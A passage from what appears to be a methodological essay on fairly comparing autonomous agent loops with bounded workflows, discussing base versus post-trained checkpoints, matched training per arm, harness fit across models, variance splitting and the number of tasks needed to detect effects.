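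The checkpoints from the second and third stages are both base models by the usual definition, but only the earlier one could serve as a test model without agent training. Outsiders often can't get such a checkpoint. The Russian technology company Yandex trained *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) in several stages, the last of which covered reasoning and agentic interaction. It published only the checkpoint from after this stage and kept the earlier one for its own comparisons. Anyone who runs the published model in both arms of a comparison is therefore testing a model already trained on tool interactions, despite the "Base" in its name.

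### Two uses of the word "base"

Many papers on agent training use "base" to mean the checkpoint where their own training starts, which has often already been through its developer's post-training. For example, Xu and colleagues call Qwen3.5-4B their base model, but it lacks the "-Base" suffix that Qwen gives its pretraining-only releases. Before they trained it, the model already did far better in Qwen Code than in Codex.

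Le and colleagues likewise label one row of their results "Base (pretrained)", but the model in it is Qwen3-8B, which is post-trained. Readers could easily mistake its scores, from 2.6% in Aider to 8.1% in OpenHands, for those of a base model. *MidTool* (2026), a paper on adding tool use during mid-training, starts from the pretraining-only release, Qwen3-8B-Base.

Readers can usually tell whether a study used a base model from the checkpoint's exact name, which tends to appear in a table of training settings. A "-Base" suffix rules out post-training but not mid-training, so readers also need to look up what the developer included in pretraining.

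### Low scores hide differences

Many base models solve few agent tasks, and when both arms score close to zero, the gap between them must be small. Suppose that autonomy doubles every model's odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column gives the standard error of the gap for 500 tasks with one attempt each.

| Invented model | Bounded arm | Autonomous arm | Gap | Standard error |
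|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak base model | 2.0% | 3.9% | 1.9 points | 1.1 |
| Stronger base model | 10.0% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 2.2 |
| Post-trained model | 30.0% | 46.2% | 16.2 points | 3.0 |

With the weak base model, the gap is less than two standard errors, so the researcher would probably report no clear difference between the arms. With the post-trained model, the gap is more than five standard errors, even though autonomy raises both models' odds of success by the same factor. The 14-point difference between the two gaps would therefore not be evidence that post-training had tilted the model towards the loop.

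A low score can also reflect the prompt instead of the model's ability. Yandex found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero on difficult mathematics and programming problems when the prompt contained no worked examples, and left the model out of that comparison. With one worked example, it solved 38.1% of the problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Yandex's model, which had the reasoning stage in its pretraining, solved 50.5% with an example and 60.4% without. Its lead was about 12 points with the example and around 60 without it, although sampling settings also differed between the two tests. In a comparison of arms, a base model could likewise fail in whichever arm had the less suitable prompt.

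A little fine-tuning raises some of these low scores considerably. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and then ran them in the ordinary version of SWE-agent. Gemma4-26B-A4B rose from 7.1% to 18.7%, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose only from 34.2% to 37.5%. The weaker model could probably repair code better than its base score suggested. But a researcher who fine-tunes a base model to raise a very low score has to choose the examples, and examples from an agent loop would again favour the autonomous arm.

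### Base and post-trained versions of one model

To see how much post-training changes the gap between a single call and an agent loop, researchers would need to run the base and post-trained versions of one model in both setups. No published study seems to do this. In *APTBench*, the base models answer isolated questions, and only their post-trained versions work as agents. Yandex tests its base model on single answers but runs agent benchmarks only after supervised fine-tuning.

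Qin and colleagues supply the agent half of the comparison, for two models on SWE-bench Verified.

| Share of runs | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Ran tests | 85.9% | 96.8% | 76.8% | 99.8% |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
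| Submitted explicitly | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Produced no patch | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

Both base models already ran tests in most of their attempts, though the copied opening steps may have encouraged this. The base and post-trained models differ more in revising an edit after a failed test and in submitting the result. Neither habit can help in a single call, which fits the argument that some of the skill from agentic post-training helps only inside an agent loop. The researchers present the comparison as descriptive because they ran the post-trained models in the original SWE-agent, without the copied steps or the hints. Post-training may also have improved the models' coding in general. Without single-call scores, it is unclear how much of MiMo's 36-point gain would also have appeared in a bounded arm.

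### What a base model can and cannot settle

Testing a base model can show whether a gap between arms exists before agentic training. The researcher would need a checkpoint with documented pretraining data that contains no agent transcripts, several prompt formats for each arm, and tasks easy enough to keep both scores well above zero. If the loop then beat the workflow by a wide margin in every reasonable format, agentic training could not fully explain the loop's advantage. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, since low scores or poor prompts could also produce that result.

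A base model is also useful as a common starting point. NVIDIA's experiment and *SynthTools* both train copies of one checkpoint differently and attribute the difference in results to the training. Researchers could likewise train one copy for each arm of a comparison.

But a base model test can't predict the gap in deployed systems. The base versions of the Qwen and MiMo models were 3.5 points apart in the loop, and the post-trained versions were 24.6 apart. Singhal and colleagues tried to predict results after fine-tuning from tests of base models that take less compute, such as predicting held-out code and agent transcripts or reconstructing a file from its edit history. Scores on these tests improved with mid-training but did not track the later agent scores closely enough to guide decisions. Qin and colleagues had more success with their direct test, which ranked four models in the same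 order before and after the light fine-tuning. They treat this only as a consistency check, since four models is a small sample and full post-training could change much more. Predicting the order of models is also easier than predicting the size of a gap between two arms.

Outsiders can't run this test on many models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release base versions of the GPT and Claude models that they sell, and some developers of open-weight models also withhold them. In 2025, *APTBench* compared base models' scores with the agent scores of their post-trained versions, but it left out Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, among others, because no base version was public.

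## Is it fairer to train a separate checkpoint for each arm?

Matched training gives each arm its own post-training, whereas using a base model removes post-training from both. A fixed workflow then gets as much training as an agent loop, and the design measures all four Y(a, t) scores. Researchers have done this fully for pairs of agent harnesses and partly for bounded arms. They still have to choose what to make equal across the arms, and that choice can determine which arm scores higher.

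### How to run the experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to compare an agent loop with a fixed locate-edit-test workflow on software repair.

1. **Starting checkpoint.** Copy one checkpoint, once for each arm.
2. **Tasks.** Set aside one pool of repair tasks for training and a separate one for testing.
3. **Reward.** Grade both arms in the same way, for example with 1 if the final patch passes the repository's tests and 0 if it doesn't.
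4. **Training.** Train each copy inside its own arm on an equal budget, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. **Testing.** Run every checkpoint in every arm on the test tasks, including the starting checkpoint.

Researchers usually drop tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward. If they did this separately for each arm, the two copies would train on different tasks. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) instead kept a task for both arms if the starting checkpoint solved it on some attempts but not all in at least one training harness. Some of these tasks will still be useful for training only one arm.

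The three questions in the earlier table need different scores. A deployment decision needs one checkpoint's two scores, a choice between designs needs Y(A, A) and Y(B, B), and a general claim needs all four. If loop training raises the workflow score above the starting checkpoint's, the model learned skills that carry over to the workflow, and if the score falls, the training made the model worse there.

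### A complete table for agent harnesses

Lee and colleagues come closest to the full experiment, though all their arms are agent harnesses. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each harness, and one more for three harnesses together, on successful transcripts from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One of their benchmarks was the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, where the model must make the right function calls over several turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in two harnesses that differ mainly in how the model writes a call.

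| Checkpoint | Run with native tool calls | Run with calls as JSON text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 44.6 | 33.5 | +11.1 |
| Trained with native tool calls | 53.8 | 0.1 | +53.7 |
| Trained with JSON text | 23.4 | 47.7 | −24.3 |
| Trained in three harnesses | 60.2 | 50.2 | +10.0 |

Under matched training, native tool calls lead by 6.1 points (53.8 vs. 47.7). A fixed-model comparison with the second checkpoint gives a lead almost nine times as large, and one with the third gives the wrong winner. The scores are averages over four training runs, so a single unlucky run is unlikely to explain these differences.

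Supervised fine-tuning on transcripts probably produces more extreme results than reinforcement learning does. When Lee and colleagues trained with GRPO instead, training in one harness did not substantially lower scores in the others, but it still changed the gap between harnesses for a fixed model. On MedAgentBench, they continued training one copy of the three-harness checkpoint in the benchmark's own harness and another in Terminus 2, with the same number of attempts for each. The copy trained in the benchmark's harness solved 74.7% of the tasks there and 31.9% in Terminus 2, a gap of 42.8 points. The copy trained in Terminus 2 solved 70.9% and 53.1%, a gap of 17.8 points. When each harness is tested with the copy trained in it, the gap is 74.7 − 53.1 = 21.6 points, about half the gap for the first copy.

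The checkpoint trained in an arm is not always the best one for it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps, the copy trained with native tool calls solved 1.7% of tasks in that harness, compared with 3.9% for the starting checkpoint and 9.2% for a copy trained in a Python-based harness. In two of the twelve cases in the main results, a checkpoint did worse in the harness it was trained in than the starting checkpoint did, although the error ranges overlap. A researcher who wants to know the best performance each design can achieve should therefore compare the best checkpoint for each arm, regardless of which harness it was trained in, and choose it using tasks outside the final test.

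### Attempts, tokens or money

An agent run usually uses far more tokens than a single call, so the two arms can't have equal numbers of both attempts and tokens. For example, if a single call writes 4,000 tokens and an agent run writes 20,000, an equal number of attempts gives the agent arm five times as many tokens.

| What the researcher holds equal | Single-call arm | Loop arm |
|---|---|---|
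| Attempts | 5,000 attempts, 20 million tokens | 5,000 attempts, 100 million tokens |
| Tokens written | 25,000 attempts, 100 million tokens | 5,000 attempts, 100 million tokens |

The loop also reads its growing history at every step and occupies a machine while its commands run, so equal spending would leave it with even fewer attempts. Equal spending suits a company that has a fixed training budget and wants the better product. Giving both arms the same number of attempts shows how much a model learns from each one, but it gives the loop more compute. To find out what each design can eventually reach, the researcher has to train both arms until their scores stop rising.

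In studies that compare one loop with another, it mostly doesn't matter whether the arms are matched on attempts, as in Lee and colleagues, or on updates, as in Kim and colleagues, because in a loop both give roughly similar amounts of practice. The gap in attempts between a bounded arm and a loop is much larger. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to repair code in single responses, using 1,600 steps of 512 responses, or about 819,000 attempts. Xu and colleagues gave each of their coding agents about 4,700. The two studies had different models and aims, but a table that combined their checkpoints would not compare the arms on equal terms.

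I would not pick one definition and hope, if the experiment can afford otherwise.

Scoring the arms at several training budgets shows whether their ranking is stable. *Kimi-Dev*, a 2025 study of a 72-billion-parameter code-repair model from Moonshot AI, fine-tuned four checkpoints on between 0 and 5,016 agent transcripts. The checkpoint that led with no transcripts lost its lead as the training set grew.

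Test-time budgets matter as much. Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a fixed pipeline when it wrote one patch and one test per task, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and used the tests to choose a patch. A version adapted to SWE-agent solved 48.6% in a single attempt. The agent therefore scored 0.6 points above the pipeline or 11.8 below it, depending on how many samples the pipeline got. Wei and colleagues' model solved 41.0% of the same benchmark with 500 patches per task and 33.6% with 20.

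### Training without an agent loop

Wei and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. During training, the model received an issue and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem, and wrote its edits in one response. A malformed response received a reward of −1. Any other response received between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text resembled the patch that the project's developers had merged, so training didn't require running any code.

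In this arm, the starting checkpoint received the right files and had one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task. It wrote well-formed edits for 12.2% of the tasks and solved 5.4%. After training, it wrote well-formed edits for 95.6% and solved 34.8%. Much of the gain seems to come from learning the format, because a copy that had only supervised fine-tuning wrote well-formed edits for 96.2% and solved 29.6%. The 29-point improvement in this bounded, single-call arm is the counterpart of the 22.6 points that Xu and colleagues' model gained in Codex. If a comparison had used the untrained checkpoint here, a weakness that training could remove would have looked like a flaw in the design.

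Other teams soon raised the scores of fixed pipelines. *Kimi-Dev* lists SWE-Swiss, a 32-billion-parameter model, at 58.2%, just below its own 60.4%, both with 40 patches and 40 tests. Kimi-Dev's training replaced text similarity with a reward based on test results, which leaves less room for shortcuts. But Wei and colleagues had already named the separate stages as a limitation, since the model can't learn from the results of its own actions, and planned to move to agentic reinforcement learning. Nearly all the 2026 experiments on training harnesses use agent loops.

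### From a fixed pipeline to an agent

The Kimi-Dev researchers treat pipeline training as preparation for agent work. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Base and took it through three stages:

- Mid-training on about 150 billion tokens of real code changes and synthetic examples.
- Supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning transcripts for two jobs, fixing the bug and writing a test that exposes it.
- Reinforcement learning on the editing step of both jobs.

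They then fine-tuned the base model and the checkpoint from each stage on the same SWE-agent transcripts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran all the resulting models in SWE-agent.

The checkpoint that had finished all three stages was the best starting point at nearly every amount of agent data. With 100 transcripts it matched the base model's best score, which required all 5,016 transcripts, or about 48 times as many tokens. It also kept solving more tasks beyond 70 turns, while the base model's gains tailed off at around 50. But without any agent transcripts, it did worse than the checkpoint from the previous stage. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had overfitted it to the pipeline's input and output format. If so, it had acquired harness fit in a bounded arm.

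Even a well-trained model could not fix one bug in the mathematics library SymPy through the pipeline. Objects of one class had an attribute they should not have had, because a distant parent class lacked a declaration. In 40 pipeline runs, Kimi-Dev never found the right file and mostly edited the class named in the report. As an agent, it wrote a short script, saw that its first fix had failed, and found the class at fault by printing the whole chain of parent classes. On tasks like this, more training for the workflow might raise Y(B, B) very little, and the loop's advantage would then be real.

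*Kimi-Dev* is still not a matched comparison. Its pipeline stages used 150 billion tokens in mid-training alone, while its largest set of agent transcripts had about 400 million. The mid-training data also included synthetic examples of reasoning and agentic interaction, which the researchers repeated four times, bringing them to roughly half of the total. The main results also don't report how the agent-adapted model scores when it is run in the pipeline again, which would show whether agent training hurts a bounded arm.

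The study complicates the idea of "a checkpoint trained for the loop", because its best agent was trained in one arm and then the other. If the loop's copy of the model may train only in the loop, matched training can understate what the loop can achieve, just as the results of AppWorld's specialist understated what its own harness could achieve.

### One checkpoint for every harness

Developers can also train a single checkpoint in many harnesses and use it in both arms. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They split a harness into five parts (system prompt, tool interface, observations, context management and workflow) and wrote three versions of each, for a total of 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B in only the basic combination and another in 18 combinations, chosen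 so that every pairing of versions from two different parts occurred equally often. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style agent tasks.

| Training | Basic harness | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic harness only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 combinations | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The basic harness's lead over the unseen combinations fell from 11.7 points to 1.0, with almost no drop in the basic harness's own score. Its lead over Claude Code fell only from 13.8 to 10.0. Variety helped most with harnesses built from the same parts, and more variety was not always better. In a test with the 4-billion-weight model, training in all 243 combinations did worse than training in the 18 on the same budget. Le and colleagues got much smaller gains from four coding harnesses, but their model could barely repair code to begin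 with.

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that changes the harness while the model trains. Between rounds, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, edits the prompts, tools and control code. A 9-billion-weight Qwen model trains on runs from the last four rounds, and the algorithm compares all attempts at a task, whichever version of the harness produced them. In its best round, the combined method solved 41.7% of the questions from GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step research, and 54.0% of the WebShop tasks. Changing only the harness reached 37.4% and 49.0%. But the researchers measured these gains on the same 100 or so tasks they used for training, and they didn't run the final model in a harness from outside the series. The result supports training a model and its harness together, but it doesn't show whether the model would be a neutral choice for comparing two arms.

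Some large models have had varied training too. Le and colleagues, citing Moonshot's Kimi team, report that Kimi K3 was trained with varied harness configurations. *Tuning the harness, not the model* (Hollon and Tangedipalli, 2026) says that NVIDIA post-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to behave consistently across agent harnesses. Hollon and Tangedipalli work for LangChain, an agent software company in NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, so this is a partner's description.

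Both models still do better in some harnesses than in others. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports that an improved harness raised Kimi K3's score on a planning benchmark's held-out tasks from 0.402 to 0.451 and cut the number of steps by more than half. LangChain's engineers raised Nemotron's score on their own test suite from about 0.80 to 0.84 by changing only prompts, tool descriptions and the code around calls.

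Even a neutral model may score differently across harnesses, because some harnesses are better. Hollon and Tangedipalli distinguish changes that would help any agent, such as a notice that a file continues past the first page, from settings that a particular model needs. One such setting is where guidance appears. After the varied training, Nemotron still followed guidance more reliably in a message during the run than in the system prompt.

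None of this training is known to have included the bounded arms that a comparison of autonomy would use. Bai and colleagues varied the procedure an agent follows, but they did not test one that consists of a single model call. The nearest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who left the chat-based Aider out of training on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles. On the hard puzzles, fine-tuning in three other harnesses raised the score in Goose from 20.7% to 46.0% but lowered the score in Aider from 17.6% to 9.8%, widening the gap from 3 points to 36. Training does not always hurt performance in an unseen harness, since on MedAgentBench the score in one rose from 50.1% to 71.8%. But a model that transfers well among agent loops may still be badly prepared for a harness that requires different behavior.

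A developer could address this by adding single calls, workflow steps and plans for approval to the training mixture. If the resulting checkpoint did as well in each arm as a specialist with the same total budget, it could replace the separate checkpoints. Lee and colleagues' copy trained on transcripts from all three harnesses beat the specialists in most of their own harnesses, but it had more data than any of them.

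### Is it worth the trouble?

A researcher comparing three arms needs four versions of the training, one per arm and one mixed. Running each version four times takes 16 training runs and 48 sets of test runs. Skipping the repeats is risky because results can vary between training runs. Lee and colleagues' three-harness checkpoint solved 16.9% of MedAgentBench in Terminus 2 in one training run, but an average of 25.1% over four. That 8.2-point difference is larger than many of the gaps researchers try to measure in such experiments.

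Making a checkpoint for each arm doesn't always require full training in each harness. Once Kimi-Dev had its pipeline training, each adaptation to SWE-agent took between several minutes and two hours. Lee and colleagues also tried a method they call harness rehearsal. They rewrote each training task so that the instructions gave away the solution, for example by listing which functions to call in which order, and the model only had to carry it out in the target harness. On the function-calling benchmark with native tool calls, the model scored 8.5% after training on transcripts from other harnesses, 32.5% after rehearsal alone and 58.8% after both, slightly above the 55.2% from direct training in that harness. On Reasoning Gym, the combination reached 37.0%, well short of the 54.7% from direct training. Rehearsal might also prepare a model for a bounded arm, by giving it the correct patch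 and having it practise writing the patch in the workflow's format, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Training methods for some bounded arms are also less developed. Wei and colleagues and *Kimi-Dev* both applied reinforcement learning to writing edits or tests, not to every step of the pipeline. Training an arm that waits for approval would require someone to judge thousands of plans, or a simulated user whose preferences the model would then learn. A poor score for such an arm could reflect the training recipe more than the design. The state of training methods doesn't always favour the loop, though. *Kimi-Dev* notes that reinforcement learning on long agent runs was often unstable in 2025, whereas a pipeline breaks the work into single responses that a program can check. A matched gap compares two designs as their training methods stood at the time, so it should be reported with a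 date.

Outside researchers can do all this only with open-weight models, and most of the complete experiments use models with about 4 billion weights, so the earlier doubts about small models apply here too. The bounded-arm studies, which used models with 70 and 72 billion weights, show that big laboratories can work with larger models. Both date from 2025, and neither trained a second copy for the loop from the same starting point on an equal budget.

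The most serious objection to matched training is that few deployers can train a model for each arm. A company that rents Claude or GPT through an API can't train a copy for its workflow, so it only needs to know how the arms compare on the model it rents. Matched training is useful to people who control the weights, such as model developers and firms that fine-tune open models, and for testing general claims about autonomy. If a developer stops training for workflows because workflows lost a fixed-model comparison, they will lose the next one too.

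## How can a comparison be made fairer when the model cannot be retrained?

Most researchers can use frontier models only through a text interface, so they cannot measure Y(B, B). They can still choose which models to run, how to request output in each arm, what to log and how many tasks to use. These choices can remove some kinds of misfit and show how much a result depends on the model.

### Several models in every arm

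A crossed design runs every model in every arm. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, execution environment, grading and stopping rules throughout. A comparison of autonomy varies the stopping rules on purpose, but the rest of the advice applies.

The models should differ in training history. A researcher could pair GPT-5 with GPT-5-Codex and add an open-weight model with a published training recipe. Closely related checkpoints are especially useful because they probably share most of their pretraining.

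The *Multi-SWE-bench* results show why one model isn't enough to compare harnesses. Across the seven models in the earlier table, the gap between OpenHands and the fixed pipeline ranged from −32.2 points with o1 to +7.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and averaged −13.4. If the seven were a random sample of models, the standard error of that average would be about 5 points. Adding tasks would hardly reduce that error, because most of it comes from differences between models.

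A crossed design removes the dependence on a single checkpoint, but it can't remove a bias that all the checkpoints share. If every model had most of its training in agent loops, the gaps might all be too large and still agree closely.

### Splitting the variance

With several models and arms, a researcher can calculate how much of the variation in scores goes with each. Wang and colleagues write the score of model m in harness h on run σ as

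y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the average of all scores, αₘ is the model's average minus μ, and βₕ is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is whatever the pair's average score has left over, and ε is the difference between one run and the pair's average. Squaring each part and summing over all runs gives four totals, which add up to the total variation.

In the invented example, the interaction is 3.5 points in every cell, the arm effect is 1.5 points and the checkpoint effect is 0.5 points. Their squares are 12.25, 2.25 and 0.25, so the interaction accounts for 83% of the variance. This percentage doesn't show which checkpoint did better in which arm, so the individual gaps are still needed.

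The averages that Wang and colleagues report for their medical tasks hide large differences between four kinds of work.

| Kind of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Work in a web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
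| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

Part of the interaction share is noise. Each pair's average comes from only three runs, so it would deviate from the prediction even if no harness suited particular models better than others. With five models, five harnesses and three independent runs, noise alone should produce an interaction share about 0.32 times the share for repeated runs (16 degrees of freedom divided by 50). On average, noise would account for 5.8 of the 11.9 percentage points of interaction. For the data workflows it would account for 12.7 of 14.1, so there is almost no evidence of interaction there. For the patient histories it would account for only 4.1 of 14.4.

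Wang and colleagues also checked which harness led for each model on each kind of task. The 95% interval for the leader's margin excluded zero in only 2 of the 20 cases. In both, the leader was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model. On the browser tasks, that model scored 0.26 in Claude Code and zero in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, so a shared developer can be a poor guide to which harness suits a model.

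Zhang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result on software repair. They ran three models in three versions of a harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal version has no retries or checks. The improved version compresses the history and returns structured errors, and the full version adds self-checking and recovery.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
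| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the variance between harnesses for a given model averages 7.8 times the variance between models in a given harness. In the medical study, the same ratio lies between 0.18 and 0.64. The choice of models and harnesses explains much of this difference. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that scored within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard, and built harnesses ranging from bare to elaborate. They don't claim that the ratio is universal.

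They also count six reversals, out of nine possible, in the ranking of two models. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one result out of 200. Reversal counts therefore need error ranges as much as averages do.

A scaffold can explain little of the overall variance and still have a large effect on one model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of 60,112 scored safety results, attributes about 0.5% of the variance to the scaffold, yet the scaffold changed one DeepSeek model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. Researchers should therefore publish every model's gap in points beside the variance shares. The shares also depend on the data analysed, because individual pass-or-fail results vary randomly much more than the average scores that Wang and colleagues used.

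### One procedure, with formats that suit each model

Evaluators often run all models in one locked harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder repair benchmark, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in the standard harness, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code. Adding one search tool to the same setup reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5.

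Zhang and colleagues accept locked harnesses as a valid way to compare models, provided that evaluators disclose the harness and claim the ranking only for that harness. They object to using one harness everywhere because its design choices suit some models better than others, and this difference remains even when every model runs on the same software.

A researcher comparing levels of autonomy can keep the procedure in each arm the same for every model and adapt only the format to each one. Every model in the loop gets the same files, commands, error messages and limits, and every model in the workflow gets the same steps in the same order. In both arms, GPT models can make edits with apply_patch, while Claude models can supply the old string and its replacement.

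Gupta and colleagues' harness handles loops this way. It fell short of five published scores, four of them on SWE-bench Pro, whose public test environments contained later versions of the code that could reveal the fix. How much the adapters contributed is unknown.

Researchers can measure how much the format contributes to the gap between the two arms by running both arms twice, once with a common format and once with adapted formats. If the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4 when the formats change, at least 6 points depended on the format. If the gap barely changes, either the format mattered little or adapting it helped both arms equally.

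Adapting one arm more than the other can introduce a new bias. Some of Gupta and colleagues' adjustments, such as telling Claude models to make more than 50 tool calls, make sense only in a loop. An experimenter who spends a week on such instructions and an hour on the workflow's prompts has tuned the autonomous arm much more. One safeguard is to tune both arms on a separate set of tasks with the same budget, then freeze them before the test.

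An adapted format also can't supply practice at working without error messages, which a single call demands.

### Signs of poor fit

Logs can show whether a model had trouble using an arm's interface. Zhang and colleagues propose the Schema Compliance Rate, the share of a model's outputs that the harness can parse without intervening. This covers tool calls in a loop and can cover file lists and edits in a workflow, including edits that fail to apply. Researchers should calculate it before the harness makes any repairs, because some harnesses, including that of Gupta and colleagues, drop malformed calls automatically.

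Raw error counts are misleading because a search that finds nothing and a test suite that reports a failing test can both return an error code, even though the model used the tool correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore had another model sort the errors into failed tool calls, programs that crashed while running, harmless errors and unclear cases. The first two categories together contained far fewer errors than the raw count.

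Early stops and missing answers need to be counted separately. In the medical study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave an answer in 46% to 100% of its runs on clinical calculations, depending on the harness. On the questions it answered in every harness, its scores ranged only from 0.10 to 0.16, so most of the difference between harnesses came from whether the model gave an answer. The scores on shared questions are only a diagnostic, because dropping the unanswered ones can leave an easier set.

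Arjmandi reports how every run ended, which a solve rate alone does not show. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 19.7% of his tasks in deepagents. Only 14 of its 80 runs finished normally, while 29 reached the time limit, 30 ended in agent errors and 7 failed for infrastructure reasons. He concludes that the low score reflects operating problems as much as capability.

If a failure appears with one model but not another, the model and harness may be a poor fit, but if it appears with every model, the harness is more likely to be at fault. Vats and Golev tested three harnesses with two models and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which recurred with both models. They also found that turns in which the agent neither edited a file nor issued a new command were associated with higher cost, so counting these turns can reveal problems that the solve rate doesn't show.

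The best check is to fix the suspected problem and rerun that arm of the comparison. Wang and colleagues turned off Hermes Agent's tool search, which had hidden the browser tools from the models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then solved 50% of 12 browser tasks, up from 17%. GPT-OSS-120B used the browser in all 24 of its runs, up from 3, but still solved none of the tasks. Hiding the tools had lowered Qwen's score, but GPT-OSS also had some other problem.

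Where the interface allows it, researchers should strictly enforce the tool-call schema in both arms. Doing so stopped the model from inventing fields in Ronacher's runs with Pi. It prevents malformed calls but not bad choices, such as the valid calls for impossible actions in Kim and colleagues' household experiments. Strict enforcement can also hide a mismatch between the model and the harness, so a short run without it is useful for detecting one.

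Researchers also have to decide how to treat runs that fail because of the software. Wang and colleagues excluded 26 runs of GPT-OSS-120B from one experiment because the serving software couldn't parse the model's responses. Since the model's own output caused some of these failures, they recalculated the results, counting every excluded run as a failure. The clear effects kept their direction and significance, but one loss shrank from 0.15 to 0.12.

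### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose a researcher runs two models in a loop and a workflow on the same 500 tasks, with one attempt each. Only discordant tasks, which one arm solves and the other doesn't, carry information about which arm is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives the approximate variance of such a paired difference as the discordant share divided by the number of tasks. If the arms disagree on 25% of the tasks, the standard error of one model's gap is

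√(0.25 / 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 points

The interaction is the difference between the two models' gaps. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 3.2 points. To detect an effect with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the effect has to be about 1.960 + 0.842 = 2.802 standard errors:

2.802 × 3.16 ≈ 8.9 points

An interaction therefore has to be about 9 points or larger for this experiment to be likely to detect it. The 80% power threshold is conventional but arbitrary, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on statistical power in language research, notes that it is often treated as a minimum.

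| Tasks on which the arms disagree | Standard error of one gap | Detectable gap | Standard error of the interaction | Detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 11.2 |

All figures except those in the first column are in points. The 25% is an assumption. In Arjmandi's paired runs, two loops disagreed on about 23% of the results with Opus 4.8 and 13% with GPT-5.5. A loop and a workflow may well disagree more often than two loops.

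The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, both models have the same discordant share, and the researcher tests only one interaction. Because both models attempt the same tasks, the errors of the two gaps may be correlated. If the same tasks tend to favour the loop for both models, with a correlation of 0.3, the detectable interaction falls to 7.4 points. If the loop tends to help one model on the tasks where it hurts the other, the detectable interaction rises.

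The 14-point interaction in the invented example would almost certainly show up. Detecting a 5-point interaction would take about 1,570 tasks, over three times as many as SWE-bench Verified has and twice as many as detecting a 5-point gap. If a smaller study finds no interaction, that is therefore weak evidence that harness fit doesn't matter.

Arjmandi's study had 80 tasks. He planned to detect average leads of 8 to 10 points, but then cut the runs per task from three to two, which raised the smallest detectable lead to about 12 points. His test of whether the native lead differed between Anthropic and OpenAI gave p = 0.60. If the two leads are independent, their intervals imply a standard error of about 5.3 points for the difference between them, so that difference would have to be about 15 points for him to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

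Running each task more times helps up to a point, but it does not make up for having too few models. If 13% of results change on a rerun, as they did on the Shandong study's hard tasks, variation between runs alone would explain about 13 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. Five runs of every task in every arm would cut that part to a fifth and lower the smallest detectable interaction from 8.9 to about 6.8 points, at five times the cost. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, going from one sample per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

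### What to report

Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure form, the Harness Card, that covers seven parts of a harness, from its tools and context to its permissions. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a paper on how to judge experiments with coding agents, adds who answers the agent's requests during a run: a person, a model acting as the user, or nobody. That matters for any arm that waits for approval. For a comparison of autonomy, the most useful details are:

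- **Checkpoint:** the exact version of each model, its reasoning settings and the dates of the runs.
- **Known training harness:** what the developer has disclosed about the tools and harnesses used in training, or "unknown" if it has disclosed nothing.
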